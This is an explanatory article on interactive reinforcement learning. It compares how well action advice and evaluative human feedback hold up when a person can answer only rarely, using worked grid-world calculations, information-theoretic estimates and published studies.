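# Action advice and evaluative feedback for reinforcement learning when human time is scarce

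## Two ways to guide a learning agent, and what scarce human time means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Learning this way takes many attempts, so researchers have long looked for ways to let a person help while the agent is still learning. This field is called interactive reinforcement learning, and much of it uses two kinds of message. Action advice tells the agent which action to take, usually before it acts. Evaluative feedback judges an action the agent has already taken, for instance as right or wrong. People tire and have other things to do, and some results suggest that advice works better than feedback when the person can respond only rarely.

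A small grid world shows the two messages side by side. The grid is five cells by five, with an exit on the right-hand edge, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. The agent loses one point for every move and gains one for reaching the exit, a scheme that *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2021) gives as the simplest setup. The agent is two cells to the left of the exit and is about to move up, which is a mistake. A person who knows the way is watching.

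With action advice, the person says "go right" before the agent moves, and the agent goes right. With evaluative feedback, the person waits, the agent moves up, and the person says "wrong". The person knows the same thing in both cases, but after "wrong" the agent still has three other moves to choose from, and it has already left the cell where the lesson applies. If the agent had gone right on its own, the person would have said "correct", and the agent would have learned as much as from the advice, provided that only one move is best.

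Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, used the same rule to build two simulated teachers, programs that stand in for the person. Both used a single table of recommended moves. One teacher announced the move in the table, and the other gave a positive judgement when the agent's move matched the table and a negative one when it did not. Much of the evidence comes from tasks about this small. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi point out that grid worlds are popular because they allow fast experiments and need no specialist knowledge from participants.

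### How the agent learns

The state is the situation the agent observes. In the plain grid, it is the agent's cell; in Pac-Man, it also includes the ghosts and the remaining food. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Researchers usually model such a task as a Markov decision process, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and the action.

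To improve its policy, the agent needs an estimate of how good each action is in the long run. That estimate is the Q-value, written Q(s, a) for action a in state s. A common method, Q-learning, revises one Q-value after every move. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, a survey of the field, give the rule as:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

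Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state the agent has reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest estimate among the actions available there. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight later rewards get. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far each new experience shifts the old estimate.

Suppose α = 0.25, γ = 0.9, and every Q-value starts at zero. The agent moves up and loses one point, so Q(up) becomes 0.25 × (−1 + 0 − 0) = −0.25. Had it moved right, Q(right) would also have become −0.25, because the next cell is not the exit and its Q-values are still zero. Only the step into the exit gets a positive Q-value, 0.25 at first. On a later pass, the update for the step before it includes 0.9 × 0.25, and moving right begins to look better than moving up. Information about the exit spreads backwards through the grid roughly one cell at a time.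 Until it reaches a cell, the agent cannot use the reward to tell good moves from bad ones there, so help from a person who can tell them apart is very valuable.

An agent that always took the action with the highest Q-value might never find out that another action was better. It therefore has to explore by trying actions whose value is still uncertain. Under the common ε-greedy rule, it picks a random action with a small probability ε and the action with the highest Q-value the rest of the time.

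Advice requires almost no change to this scheme. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, observe that a learner of this type can treat advice as "a particularly lucky form of exploration", making the suggested move and learning from the reward that follows. But the starting values can change how much the advice helps. In the grid example, after the agent obeys "go right", it values that move at −0.25 and untried moves at zero, so on its next visit it will prefer an untried move. Torrey and Taylor found that agents with such optimistic starting values delay repeating advised actions, so they used pessimistic values in their experiments.

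### From the person's answer to the agent's behaviour

Using feedback requires a further decision about how the agent should learn from it, because "wrong" is neither a number nor a move. Reward shaping turns it into a number. The agent adds a human term F to the task's own reward R and learns from the sum, R′ = R + F. If "wrong" counts as −1, the move up in the grid now gets a reward of −2, Q(up) falls to −0.5 instead of −0.25, and the agent will be slower to try that move again. The method is simple, but a known weakness is that extra reward can change which policy is best. If the bonus for a good move is large enough, an agent can earn more by circling back to collect it again than by leaving through the exit.

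Policy shaping uses a person's feedback to influence the choice of action directly, without changing the reward. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues described this approach using a learner that keeps two sets of probabilities over the actions, one from its own experience and one from the person's right-or-wrong labels. The learner multiplies the two to choose an action.

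Advice and evaluative feedback can each enter the learning process in several ways. Najar and Chetouani distinguish four points at which a person's input can enter: the reward, the Q-values, the policy and the single decision. They find work using both advice and feedback at the first three points, but for the single decision they list only advice about what to do next. As early as 1992, Clouse and Utgoff used advice for reward shaping by rewarding an agent for the moves its teacher proposed.

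In practice, each type of guidance has become tied to one way of learning from it. *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020) separates how a person instructs an agent from how the agent uses the instruction, but still treats feedback as reward shaping and advice as policy shaping. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe policy shaping as turning human input into action advice. When an experiment follows either convention, switching from feedback to advice also changes the learning algorithm, so the result cannot show which change mattered.

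### A shifting vocabulary

The vocabulary makes such mix-ups easy. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) observe in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a common classification of human feedback, and the names for the two channels support this observation.

| Work | Message that names an action | Message that judges an action |
|---|---|---|
| Bignold and colleagues | informative advice | evaluative advice |
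| Najar and Chetouani | contextual instruction, a form of guidance | evaluative feedback or critique |
| Arzate Cruz and Igarashi | action advice | binary or scalar-valued critique |
| Krening | action advice | critique |
| Griffith and colleagues | none | feedback, treated as policy advice |

Griffith and colleagues caused confusion by naming their algorithm Advise, although it takes only right-or-wrong labels that arrive after the move. Bignold and colleagues describe it as a system in which the person recommends actions, and they cite it as evidence that agents learn faster from advice than from feedback. The 2013 experiments by Griffith and colleagues cannot support that claim, because they compare four ways of using the same labels, and the simulated teacher never recommends a move.

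Some messages are neither purely advice nor purely evaluative feedback. In Najar and Chetouani's survey, corrective feedback comes after the agent acts but specifies the action it should have taken, so it has the content of advice and the timing of feedback. *CueLearner* (2025) uses relative feedback, which indicates how to improve an action without giving the best one. In language model fine-tuning, people usually compare two outputs and pick the better one, which Metz and colleagues consider a very limited way to give feedback.

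A person giving advice must also know the right action in advance, while a person giving evaluative feedback may only need to recognise a good result. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) gives the example of a task that is too difficult for the trainer to demonstrate, though the trainer can usually still tell good behaviour from bad.

### Three kinds of scarcity

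Bignold and colleagues name a person's time and skill as two major barriers to human help. Scarce time can mean three different things, which researchers often treat as one.

The person may answer on only a fraction of the agent's steps, called the availability (L). Griffith and colleagues vary L in their experiments, along with the accuracy (C), which is the probability that an answer agrees with the best action. Their simulated teacher answers at random moments, so with L = 0.1, about one step in ten gets a label, whether or not anything important happened there. The total number of answers has no limit, however, and a run of a million steps at that availability yields about 100,000.

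A query budget, B, caps the total number of queries. Torrey and Taylor use trained agents as teachers and let them give advice only a fixed number of times. *Learning to Teach Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) includes a finite budget in its definition of a teaching task and tracks how much remains at each step. Someone has to choose when to use the budget. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent chooses, asking only when its learning stalls or gets worse. The paper criticizes earlier feedback methods for assuming abundant answers.

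Or the person may be away while the agent runs and only able to review recordings afterwards. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends that person and agent work independently, because the human advisor can quickly become the bottleneck. *The World Won't Wait* (2026), in which a teacher reviews the runs of students that had to act in real time, notes that recordings don't show what an untried action would have led to. It addresses this by letting the teacher try alternatives from saved states in a paused or slowed environment.

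The human's absence when the agent acts changes how action advice compares with evaluative feedback. Advice to "go right" that arrives a day later cannot change the move. It can only serve as corrective feedback, so it loses any advantage that depended on arriving in time.

Lowering availability, L, does not necessarily reduce the total human effort. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021), a simulated agent learned to drive an underpowered car up a hill, using each piece of action advice once and then discarding it. A simulated teacher that answered at every step with perfect accuracy gave an average of 54,083 pieces of advice per experiment. The average rose to 134,590 at 47% availability and 95% accuracy, and to 193,170 at 24% availability and 47% accuracy. The agents with poorer help learned more slowly and took more steps, which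 gave the teacher more occasions to answer. Because accuracy fell along with availability, these figures do not isolate the effect of either.

Both L and B count answers, which is only a rough measure of time because working out which move to advise may take longer than judging a move. For this reason, Bignold and colleagues recorded how long each answer took in their trial with human participants.

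### What the claim is

The claim at issue is that, as the availability L of help falls, learning with advice keeps a larger share of its benefit than learning with feedback. A channel's benefit at availability L is the agent's performance with that help minus the same agent's performance alone. The share it keeps is this benefit divided by its benefit at full availability. A second version of the claim replaces L with a budget B that shrinks from an ample starting level.

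This differs from the weaker claim that advice is better at every level of help. Suppose, for example, that advice raises an agent's score by 60 points with constant help and by 30 with help on a tenth of the steps, while feedback raises it by 40 and 20. Advice is better at both levels, but both keep half of their benefit, so scarcity favours neither. If feedback instead raises the score by 70 and 20 points, advice is worse when help is constant, but the claim about scarcity is true because advice keeps a larger share of its benefit. An experiment that tests the claim must therefore measure both advice and feedback at two or more levels of help and compare them with an unaided agent. There is little reason to expect the same answer for every task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that the best type of feedback can vary with the task, the person giving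 it and the agent, and can change as the agent learns.

Krening reports that, in simulation, an agent given advice on 20% of its steps learned faster than one given critique on 98%. The two agents also used different algorithms to learn from this input, so the type of input may not explain the difference.

Advice and feedback could differ in effectiveness for several reasons. One piece of advice may carry more information than one judgement, or it may help because it arrives before the mistake. The learning algorithm may store and reuse one kind of answer better than the other. People may also answer more often and more accurately when they advise than when they judge.

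## How much one answer tells the agent

Suppose an agent is in a state with n possible actions, exactly one of which is best, and it considers each equally likely to be the best one. Information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Identifying the best of n actions therefore takes log₂ n bits. A single piece of correct action advice provides all of this information, which is 2 bits when there are four actions and 3 bits when there are eight.

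What a right-or-wrong label tells the agent depends on the action it tried. If it picked at random, the person says "right" with probability 1/n and "wrong" otherwise. When "right" has probability p, the label carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, which reaches one full bit only when p is one half. For a random try among four actions, H(1/4) is 0.81. Hearing "right" would be worth the full 2 bits, but that happens only a quarter of the time, and "wrong" rules out a single action and is worth 0.42. With eight actions the average drops to 0.54 bits. Adding actions therefore makes advice more informative and labels less so.

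A common shortcut is to count every yes-or-no label as one bit. Bignold and colleagues, for example, compare three bits for advice among eight actions with "a single bit" for an evaluation. The true ratio is about 5.5 to 1, not 3 to 1, so the shortcut understates the advantage of advice. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2020) use the same shortcut in *One-bit Supervision for Image Classification*, where a system guesses what an image shows and asks a person whether the guess is right. They concede, though, that a question about one class yields less than a bit. An agent with no idea of the answer could get a full bit only by asking about half of the options at once, for example "is it up or down?". *PAC Learning with Query Feedback* (2026) analyses questions of this kind, but Hu and colleagues avoided them because they make the labeller's work much harder.

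### Finding the best action by elimination

The same comparison can be made in numbers of answers. Suppose the agent tries the actions in random order, never repeats one the person has rejected, and stops as soon as it knows which is best. If the best action comes k-th in the order, it needs k labels. The exception is when the best action comes last, because n − 1 rejections already identify it. The average number of labels is

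[1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) + (n − 1)] / n = (n − 1)(n + 2) / (2n)

| Actions | Bits in correct advice | Bits in a label on a random action | Average labels needed to find the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.81 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.54 | 4.375 |

In every row, one piece of correct advice is enough to identify the best action. With only two actions, the feedback "wrong" also identifies it, so advice has no advantage.

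With four actions, an unaided agent picks the best one a quarter of the time. Its chance rises to one half after one label, three quarters after two, and one after three. In general, with n actions, b labels give a chance of (b + 1)/n. With four actions, cutting help from three answers per state to one therefore does not reduce the benefit of advice, but it reduces the benefit of labels to a third. With eight actions, cutting from seven answers to one reduces the benefit of labels to a seventh.

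Once answers are so rare that most states never get one, however, halving the number of states with an answer halves the benefit of both advice and labels. Labels are still worth a third as much as advice, and that ratio stays the same as answers become rarer. On this argument, advice holds up better than labels mainly as help falls from several answers per state to about one. The calculation also assumes that the agent remembers every rejection and learns nothing from the task's own reward or from similar states.

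### When the person makes mistakes

Now let each answer be correct with probability C, the accuracy, and let mistaken advice fall evenly on the other n − 1 actions. Advice then carries

log₂ n + C log₂ C + (1 − C) log₂[(1 − C)/(n − 1)]

bits. Engineers rate brain-computer interfaces, which let a user select an option through brain signals, with the same formula, as in *An Efficient Frequency Recognition Method Based on Likelihood Ratio Test*. With four actions and 80% accuracy, it gives 0.96 bits, about half of what perfect advice carries.

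Human errors remove a larger share of the information from labels than from advice. When the agent tries a random action, the person says "right" with probability 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The label's information is H(0.35) minus the uncertainty added by the person's errors, H(0.8), or 0.93 − 0.72 = 0.21 bits, about a quarter of what an error-free label carries. Because most random tries are bad moves, mistaken approvals (0.15 of all labels) are nearly as common as correct ones (0.20). An action that the person calls "right" is the best one only 57% of the time, compared with 80% for an action the person advises. With eight actions instead of four, the 57% falls to 36%.

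*Evaluating True BCI Communication Rate through Mutual Information and Language Models* lists the assumptions behind the formula for advice, including that all options are equally likely and that errors are spread evenly. If a person only confuses left with right and up with down, advice at 80% accuracy carries 1.28 bits instead of 0.96, because each answer leaves just two candidates. The comparison also assumes that advice and evaluative feedback are equally accurate, but the people in the trial by Bignold and colleagues were more accurate when they advised.

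An agent that gets several answers for the same state can reduce the effect of mistakes by following the majority. If each answer is 80% accurate and errors are independent, most of the answers will be correct about 90% of the time with three answers and 94% of the time with five. But an agent that visits a state 20 times at an availability of 0.1 gets only two answers there on average, and if they conflict, there is no majority to follow.

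Elimination is especially fragile, because one mistaken "wrong" permanently discards the best action and one mistaken "right" ends the search too early. If answers are 80% accurate, following a single piece of advice succeeds 80% of the time, while elimination succeeds 80% of the time with two actions, 62% with four and 42% with eight. An agent that keeps probabilities instead of ruling actions out can recover from a mistake, but it needs more answers to do so.

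### What learning theory has proved

Theorists have studied nearly the same contrast in multiclass online learning, where a learner receives items one at a time and assigns each to one of k classes. After each guess, the learner sees the true class if it has full information, but only whether it was right if it has bandit feedback. Both kinds of feedback arrive after the guess, so the comparison isolates the content of advice from its timing.

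Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, compared the mistakes that the best possible learner makes under each kind of feedback. They first assumed that one of the learner's candidate rules is always right. With k classes, bandit feedback then multiplies the number of mistakes by at most 8k log k for any set of candidate rules, and by at least (k − 1)/2 for some sets. The lower bound comes from a guessing game much like the elimination above, in which a player looking for one of k equally likely classes makes at least (k − 1)/2 wrong guesses on average. For four classes that is 1.5 wrong guesses. The player also needs to hear a final "right" in three cases out of four, which adds 0.75 labels and gives the 2.25 in the table.

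For four classes, the bounds on how much bandit feedback multiplies the worst-case number of mistakes are 1.5 and about 44, too far apart to predict anything about a small grid world. They do establish that this factor grows roughly in proportion to the number of options. Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024), in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification*, removed the logarithm from the upper bound for learners that may randomise their guesses, making the factor at most proportional to k, the number of classes. They also note that the two kinds of feedback are identical when there are only two classes.

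When no candidate rule is perfect, telling the learner only whether its guess was right, instead of giving it the correct class, can increase mistakes by a much smaller factor. Daniely and Halbertal showed that this factor is at most about √k, counting only mistakes beyond those of the best rule. Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* that the matching lower bound relied on items with many correct classes. They proved that with one correct class per item and a moderate number of candidate rules, the more limited feedback does not increase the leading term over a long run. With a larger set of rules, the factor of √k returns.

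These results all count mistakes when the teacher responds on every round. Work on PAC learning ("probably approximately correct") instead counts the examples a learner needs to reach a given error rate with high probability, which is closer to a query budget. The simplest method for right-or-wrong feedback is to guess at random. With k classes, about one guess in k is right and reveals the true class, so the learner needs about k times as many examples as it would if it were told the correct class each time. Hanneke, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback*, do better by first learning to halve the list of plausible classes, then guessing only within the shorter list, and repeating this until one class remains. They proved that the number of examples depends on how many alternatives remain plausible across the items, which can be far fewer than k for each. An agent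 that can already rule out most of its actions therefore needs fewer extra examples when it is told only whether its choice was right.

*The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (Erez, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest link to scarcity. With one correct action per situation and no guarantee that any candidate policy is perfect, the learner needs on the order of 1/ε² + k/ε answers, multiplied by a factor for the number of candidate policies, where k is the number of actions and ε is how far the final policy may fall short of the best candidate. For eight actions and ε = 0.01, the two terms are 10,000 and 800, so the number of actions has little effect. At ε = 0.25 they are 16 and 32, so the term that depends on the number of actions is the larger one. The formula leaves out constants and logarithms, so these figures show only a trend. That trend supports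 the claim, because never seeing the correct action adds proportionally most to the number of answers needed when the learner has few answers and must settle for a rough policy.

### From single choices to sequences

In most classification tasks, a wrong guess does not affect which item comes next. In a grid world, a wrong move takes the agent to another cell, and it cannot rule out more actions in the first cell until it returns. The person must also judge a move by where it leads in the long run. If the person can do that and the agent returns, the count of labels per state carries over to sequential tasks. Some of the bounds on mistakes can also carry over if the person responds to every move, because Filmus and colleagues proved theirs even for an opponent who chooses each item based on the learner's earlier guesses. But such bounds count wrong moves without measuring the reward lost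 to each. The bounds on numbers of examples do not carry over directly, because they assume that items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, whereas an agent's moves help determine which states it sees.

Sequences also make it important what the person judges. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, analyse a learner that must find a hidden sequence of h correct steps with m options at each. Their measure of difficulty grows as follows:

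| What the feedback reveals | Difficulty grows as | With 4 options and 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole sequence is correct | mʰ | about 1,000,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | m × h | 40 |
| The correct step at the first mistake | h | 10 |
| All the correct steps | a constant | no growth |

Feedback about a step is vastly more informative than a verdict on the whole attempt. Correcting a mistake rather than only locating it makes a difference of a factor of m, the number of options, much as in the elimination count. The learner in this example submits complete sequences and never has to find its way back to a state.

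*Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (2019) also proves that a learner that watches an expert has an exponential advantage over one that has only the task's reward. The tasks were designed for the proof, and the comparison does not include a person who labels each move, so the result is not evidence that advice has an exponential advantage over evaluative feedback.

### Where the argument weakens

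Many states have more than one acceptable action. Suppose the agent knows that two of four actions are acceptable, and every pair is equally likely. If the person names one of the two at random, three of the six possible pairs remain, so the advice carries one bit. Labeling a random action as acceptable or not also leaves three pairs, so a label carries one bit too. Advice is still more useful because it always gives the agent an acceptable action, whereas a label does so half the time. But the agent needs only 1.5 labels on average to be sure of an acceptable action, compared with 2.25 when only one of the four is acceptable.

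Advice can even tell the agent less than evaluative feedback does. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a problem with three possible answers and two possible cases. In the first case, answer 1 is acceptable on every question, along with either 2 or 3 depending on the question. In the second, only 2 and 3 are acceptable, and both are acceptable on every question. A learner that tries answer 1 once and is told whether it is right knows which case it is in, and can then give the same correct answer to every question. If a teacher instead demonstrates correct answers but happens never to show answer 1, the learner can't tell which case it is in, however many demonstrations it sees.

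The example depends on an unhelpful teacher and an unusual set of possibilities. In the more favourable case of finitely many candidate standards for correctness, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) gives a learning rule whose mistakes grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A simpler majority rule can make mistakes in proportion to the number of candidates. How much an agent learns from demonstrations therefore depends partly on its learning algorithm.

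Labels also get closer to advice in information as the agent improves. If the agent's favourite action is best with probability p and the other n − 1 are equally likely, a label on the favourite carries H(p) bits and correct advice carries H(p) + (1 − p) log₂(n − 1). With four actions, a label carries 1 bit and advice 1.79 at p = 0.5, compared with 0.47 and 0.63 at p = 0.9. In an experiment by Hu and colleagues on images with 100 classes, the system guessed about 25,300 of 47,000 correctly, so each label carried almost one bit. A label on a random guess would have carried 0.08.

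On average, a right-or-wrong label cannot carry more information than the correct answer, because anyone who knows the correct answer can work out whether the learner's guess was right. *bits per sample*, an essay on training language models, concludes that the label carries more once the learner succeeds more than half the time. However, it averages the label's information over right and wrong guesses, while counting the correct answer's information only when the guess is right.

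More detailed feedback could carry as much information as advice. A score on a five-point scale can carry up to 2.3 bits, more than advice that picks one of four actions, if the person uses all five points consistently and the agent knows how scores relate to the best action. However, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report that the numerical rewards people give are usually not optimal.

For continuous actions such as steering angles, the formulas need a tolerance. If the agent must find the right 10-degree window in a range of 180 degrees, correct advice carries 4.2 bits, a label on a random angle carries 0.31, and finding the window by elimination takes 9.4 labels on average. Narrowing the window increases the calculated advantage of advice over labels without limit, but people can name angles only so precisely. Neighbouring angles also tend to have similar results, so one rejection can rule out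 several windows, and signals such as "more to the left" can narrow the range even faster.

Some information makes no difference to the return, the total reward the agent collects. If all four moves from a cell are equally good, advice to go right may reveal the person's habits, but it cannot improve the agent's return. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) suggest that language models have this problem when they learn from worked solutions, because they cannot tell which details matter. They let a model adjust only 13 numbers while it trained on school mathematics problems. Rewarding correct final answers raised its score from 76% to 91%, while imitating solutions raised it to 83%. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues more generally that a few bits about success can be worth more than many about incidental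 detail. However, Morris and colleagues limited how much the model could store, not how many answers it received, and a worked solution contains far more incidental detail than the name of one move.

Finally, how much a person can tell the agent per minute also depends on how long each answer takes. Hu and colleagues timed three people checking an image classifier's guesses among 1,000 classes, half of them correct. Each check took 2.72 seconds, while they cite about a minute for choosing the correct class from scratch. At those speeds, and ignoring errors, checking yields about 0.37 bits per second and naming the class about 0.17. If the classifier guessed at random, checking would yield only 0.004 bits per second. Choosing one of four moves in a small grid world should take far less than a minute, so checking can save much less time there.

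## Why it matters that advice comes before the action

Advice carries more information than feedback, and it also takes effect sooner. Advice given before an action can change that action, and therefore the states the agent reaches and the rewards it collects. Feedback on the same action can influence only later choices, and the agent gets positive feedback only after it has found a good action on its own.

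Suppose a task requires ten correct moves in a row. At each step the agent has four actions, only one of them correct, and a wrong move ends the attempt, called an episode. The only reward comes after the tenth move. An agent that chooses at random earns the reward in an episode with probability 0.25¹⁰, or about one in a million.

Now suppose a person gives correct advice on a randomly chosen fifth of the steps (an availability L of 0.2), and the agent always follows it. The chance of a correct move at each step rises from 0.25 to

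0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.40

and the chance of completing the first episode rises to 0.40¹⁰, about one in 9,500. That is 110 times as high, because the improvement at each step, a factor of 1.6, compounds over ten steps. If the person gives evaluative feedback on a fifth of the steps instead, the chance stays at one in a million. Each label concerns a state that the agent has already left and will not see again until the next episode.

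The factor of 110 is a large advantage for advice, but cutting availability to 0.2 still removes 99.99% of the benefit, since an agent advised at every step would complete the first episode every time. The result is very different if we count moves instead. The table shows the average number of moves the agent needs to complete the chain for the first time, if it keeps trying and learns nothing along the way.

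| What a wrong move does | No help | Advice on a fifth of steps | Advice on every step | Share of the saving that remains at a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the agent stays where it is | 40 | 25 | 10 | 50% |
| Takes the agent one step back | 177,000 | 800 | 10 | 99.6% |
| Sends the agent back to the start | 1,398,000 | 15,900 | 10 | 98.9% |

When mistakes have serious consequences, unaided search is so slow that even occasional advice removes nearly all wasted moves. Whether scarce advice still counts as valuable therefore depends on whether an experimenter measures success on one attempt or the total effort of learning.

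Without advice, a Q-learning agent whose estimates all start at zero moves at random until it first reaches the goal, if the task gives a reward only there. For a simplified class of tasks, Whitehead (1991) proved that the expected search time grows exponentially with the greatest possible distance from the goal whenever a random move is more likely to lead away from the goal than towards it. If both are equally likely, the growth is only linear. In the chain where a mistake moves the agent back one step, a random move leads away with probability 0.75. Advice on a share L of the steps reduces this probability to 0.75 × (1 − L), which falls below one half once L exceeds a third. At L = 0.2 the search time still grows exponentially, but each extra step of distance multiplies it by about 1.5 instead of 3.

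### When the agent remembers the answers

Judging feedback by the first episode is unfair, because feedback helps only through what the agent remembers. Suppose the agent visits the same state ten times, chooses at random unless the person advises it, and remembers what the person says there. At L = 0.2, its chance of receiving advice at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. To hear "right" on a given visit, it must pick the best action (probability 0.25) and the person must respond (0.2), so this happens on 5% of visits. Its chance of hearing "right" at least once in ten visits is therefore 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. If the person responded on every visit, the chances would be 1 for advice and 0.94 for "right", so responding on only 20% of visits preserves 89% of the benefit of advice and 43% of the benefit of "right" labels.

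These figures assume that the person responds at random moments and never makes a mistake. They also leave out what the agent can learn from being told "wrong". An agent that rules out rejected actions has a 54% chance of knowing the best one after ten visits, and even when it is unsure, it chooses from a shorter list. On its next visit it picks the best action 71% of the time, compared with 92% for an agent that remembers advice.

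Timing explains little of this gap. A correction after the move, such as "you should have gone right", would also have reached the agent with probability 0.89. The effect of timing can be measured in the chain where a wrong move ends the episode, by counting the episodes that fail before the agent knows the correct move at all ten steps. With advice at L = 0.2, the agent receives advice on 20% of visits to an unfamiliar step and makes a wrong move on 60%. It therefore fails an average of three times at each step before receiving advice, or 30 times over the ten steps. The same calculation gives the other rows.

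| What the agent remembers | Failed episodes with an answer at every step | Failed episodes with an answer on a fifth of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Advice before the move | 0 | 30 |
| The correct move, named afterwards | 7.5 | 37.5 |
| "Right" and "wrong" labels | 15 | 75 |
| "Right" labels only | 30 | 150 |

Naming the correct move before the agent acts, rather than after, prevents 7.5 failures at both levels of availability, because it spares the agent one random guess per step and three quarters of those guesses would have been wrong. The advantage of naming the correct move afterwards over using both kinds of label grows from 7.5 failures to 37.5 when answers are rarer. So if an agent remembers answers and keeps returning to the same states, receiving the answer before acting prevents a fixed number of failures, but labels fall further behind as answers become rarer because they give less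 information than naming the correct move.

Intermediate rewards also make the timing of advice less important. If the task gives a reward after the fifth move, the agent needs only five correct moves in a row to start learning from its own experience. Advice at L = 0.2 then raises the chance of reaching that first reward in the first episode about tenfold rather than 110-fold.

### Getting back to the state where the feedback applies

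The count of failed episodes relies on the agent restarting from the same place after every mistake. In many tasks a wrong move leads somewhere else, and the agent may take a long time to return. Whitehead identified this as the main weakness of learning from a critic, an observer who calls each move right or wrong with some fixed probability. The critic's judgement "arrives late", when the agent is already in a neighbouring state where it is of no use.

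Even so, Whitehead proved that a critic can remove the exponential growth. With a critic, the expected search time is at most proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times the greatest distance from the goal, divided by the probability that the critic responds. If the critic responds to one move in five instead of every move, this upper limit rises fivefold. This mild increase counts against any general claim that feedback stops working when it is rare. But the limit still grows with the number of states, which Whitehead found disappointing.

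If the agent can undo a move that the critic rejects, the number of states stops mattering. Suppose one action in four is good and the critic catches every mistake. Each step then takes an average of four tries and three reversals, so the ten-step chain takes 70 moves on average, however many other states surround it. Starting over has a similar effect.

Whitehead also noted that an agent can use feedback immediately, without returning to the same state, if neighbouring states have the same best action and the agent generalises between them. In a corridor where the correct move is always to the right, feedback in the first cell helps in the second, so it can improve even the first episode. Feedback therefore leaves the first episode unchanged only when each step has to be learned separately.

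### A simulated robot in a kitchen

*Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks* (Koert, Kircher and colleagues, 2020) tested both channels on a task much like the chain. A robot has to finish a cocktail by pouring lemon juice and sugar, but no chocolate, into a bowl. The task has 648 states and seven actions, such as going to the shelf, grasping an ingredient and pouring. The robot gets 100 points for a finished cocktail, loses 100 for pouring onto the floor or adding the wrong ingredient, and gets no points for other steps.

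Their design makes it easier than usual to separate the effect of the message type from the effect of the learning algorithm, because suggestions and feedback both update the same table of scores. A suggestion adds one point to the suggested action in that state, and feedback adds or subtracts one point for the action the robot took. The simulated teacher answered with probability 1.0 or 0.2 and was always correct, unlike the 20 people who later taught the same robot. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times.

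Advice made learning up to ten times as fast. Feedback was "slightly slower" than advice, which Koert and colleagues attribute to its inability to guide exploration. Both channels still helped at a probability of 0.2. The researchers give only learning curves, without figures for how much of its benefit each channel lost between 1.0 and 0.2. Neither result shows that advice kept a larger share of its benefit, because "up to ten times" is a best case for advice and "slightly slower" compares the two channels with each other. The modest gap between them is closer to the gap calculated for an agent that remembers answers than to the factor of 110 calculated for a first episode.

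In another condition, the simulated teacher could only veto actions that would have led to disaster, before the robot carried them out, and learning still sped up. A veto comes before the action, as advice does, but it only judges the planned move and doesn't name the correct one, so this condition roughly tests how much timing helps by itself. Suppose that in the ten-step chain the person can veto one planned move on a fifth of the steps, and the agent then picks a different action at random. The chance of a correct move rises only from 0.25 to 0.30, but the chance of completing the first episode rises about sixfold.

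An agent can also follow advice, then forget it and learn only from the reward, as Torrey and Taylor's learners did. Najar and Chetouani note that this does not give the person full control over learning. If the agent takes an advised step early in the chain and then fails later, it learns nothing about that step.

Kircher (2019), in *Learning from Human Feedback*, tested this on the task of driving an underpowered car up a hill. On 5% of steps, a simulated teacher advised the agent to accelerate in the direction the car was already moving. Over 20 training runs, advice that the agent followed once and then discarded did not substantially improve on learning alone. The car needs to keep accelerating in one direction to build momentum, and a single advised move among the agent's own choices cannot achieve that. When the agent instead built a lasting model from the teacher's answers and ignored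 the task's own reward, advice and feedback produced similar learning curves.

Kircher found that discarded advice could even do harm in a small grid world where agents received advice on half of the steps. These agents failed to reach any goal in 8.8% of test episodes, compared with 3% for agents trained without advice. One possible reason is that agents guided toward good actions get little practice at recovering from mistakes.

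### Adding guidance to feedback

Studies with human teachers suggest that people want to influence the next action even when the interface only lets them judge the last one. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Breazeal, 2006), people trained a simulated robot, Sophie, to bake a cake. The task has more than 10,000 states, and many actions, such as putting the spoon in the oven, end in failure. In a first study, participants could only send rewards, but they used them to guide future actions as well as to judge past ones. Some rewarded an object to suggest that Sophie use it.

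The researchers then let the teacher also point to an object, which limited the robot's choice to actions involving that object. Compared with feedback alone, this guidance reduced the number of training trials needed by an average of 49% with non-expert teaching and 30% with expert teaching.

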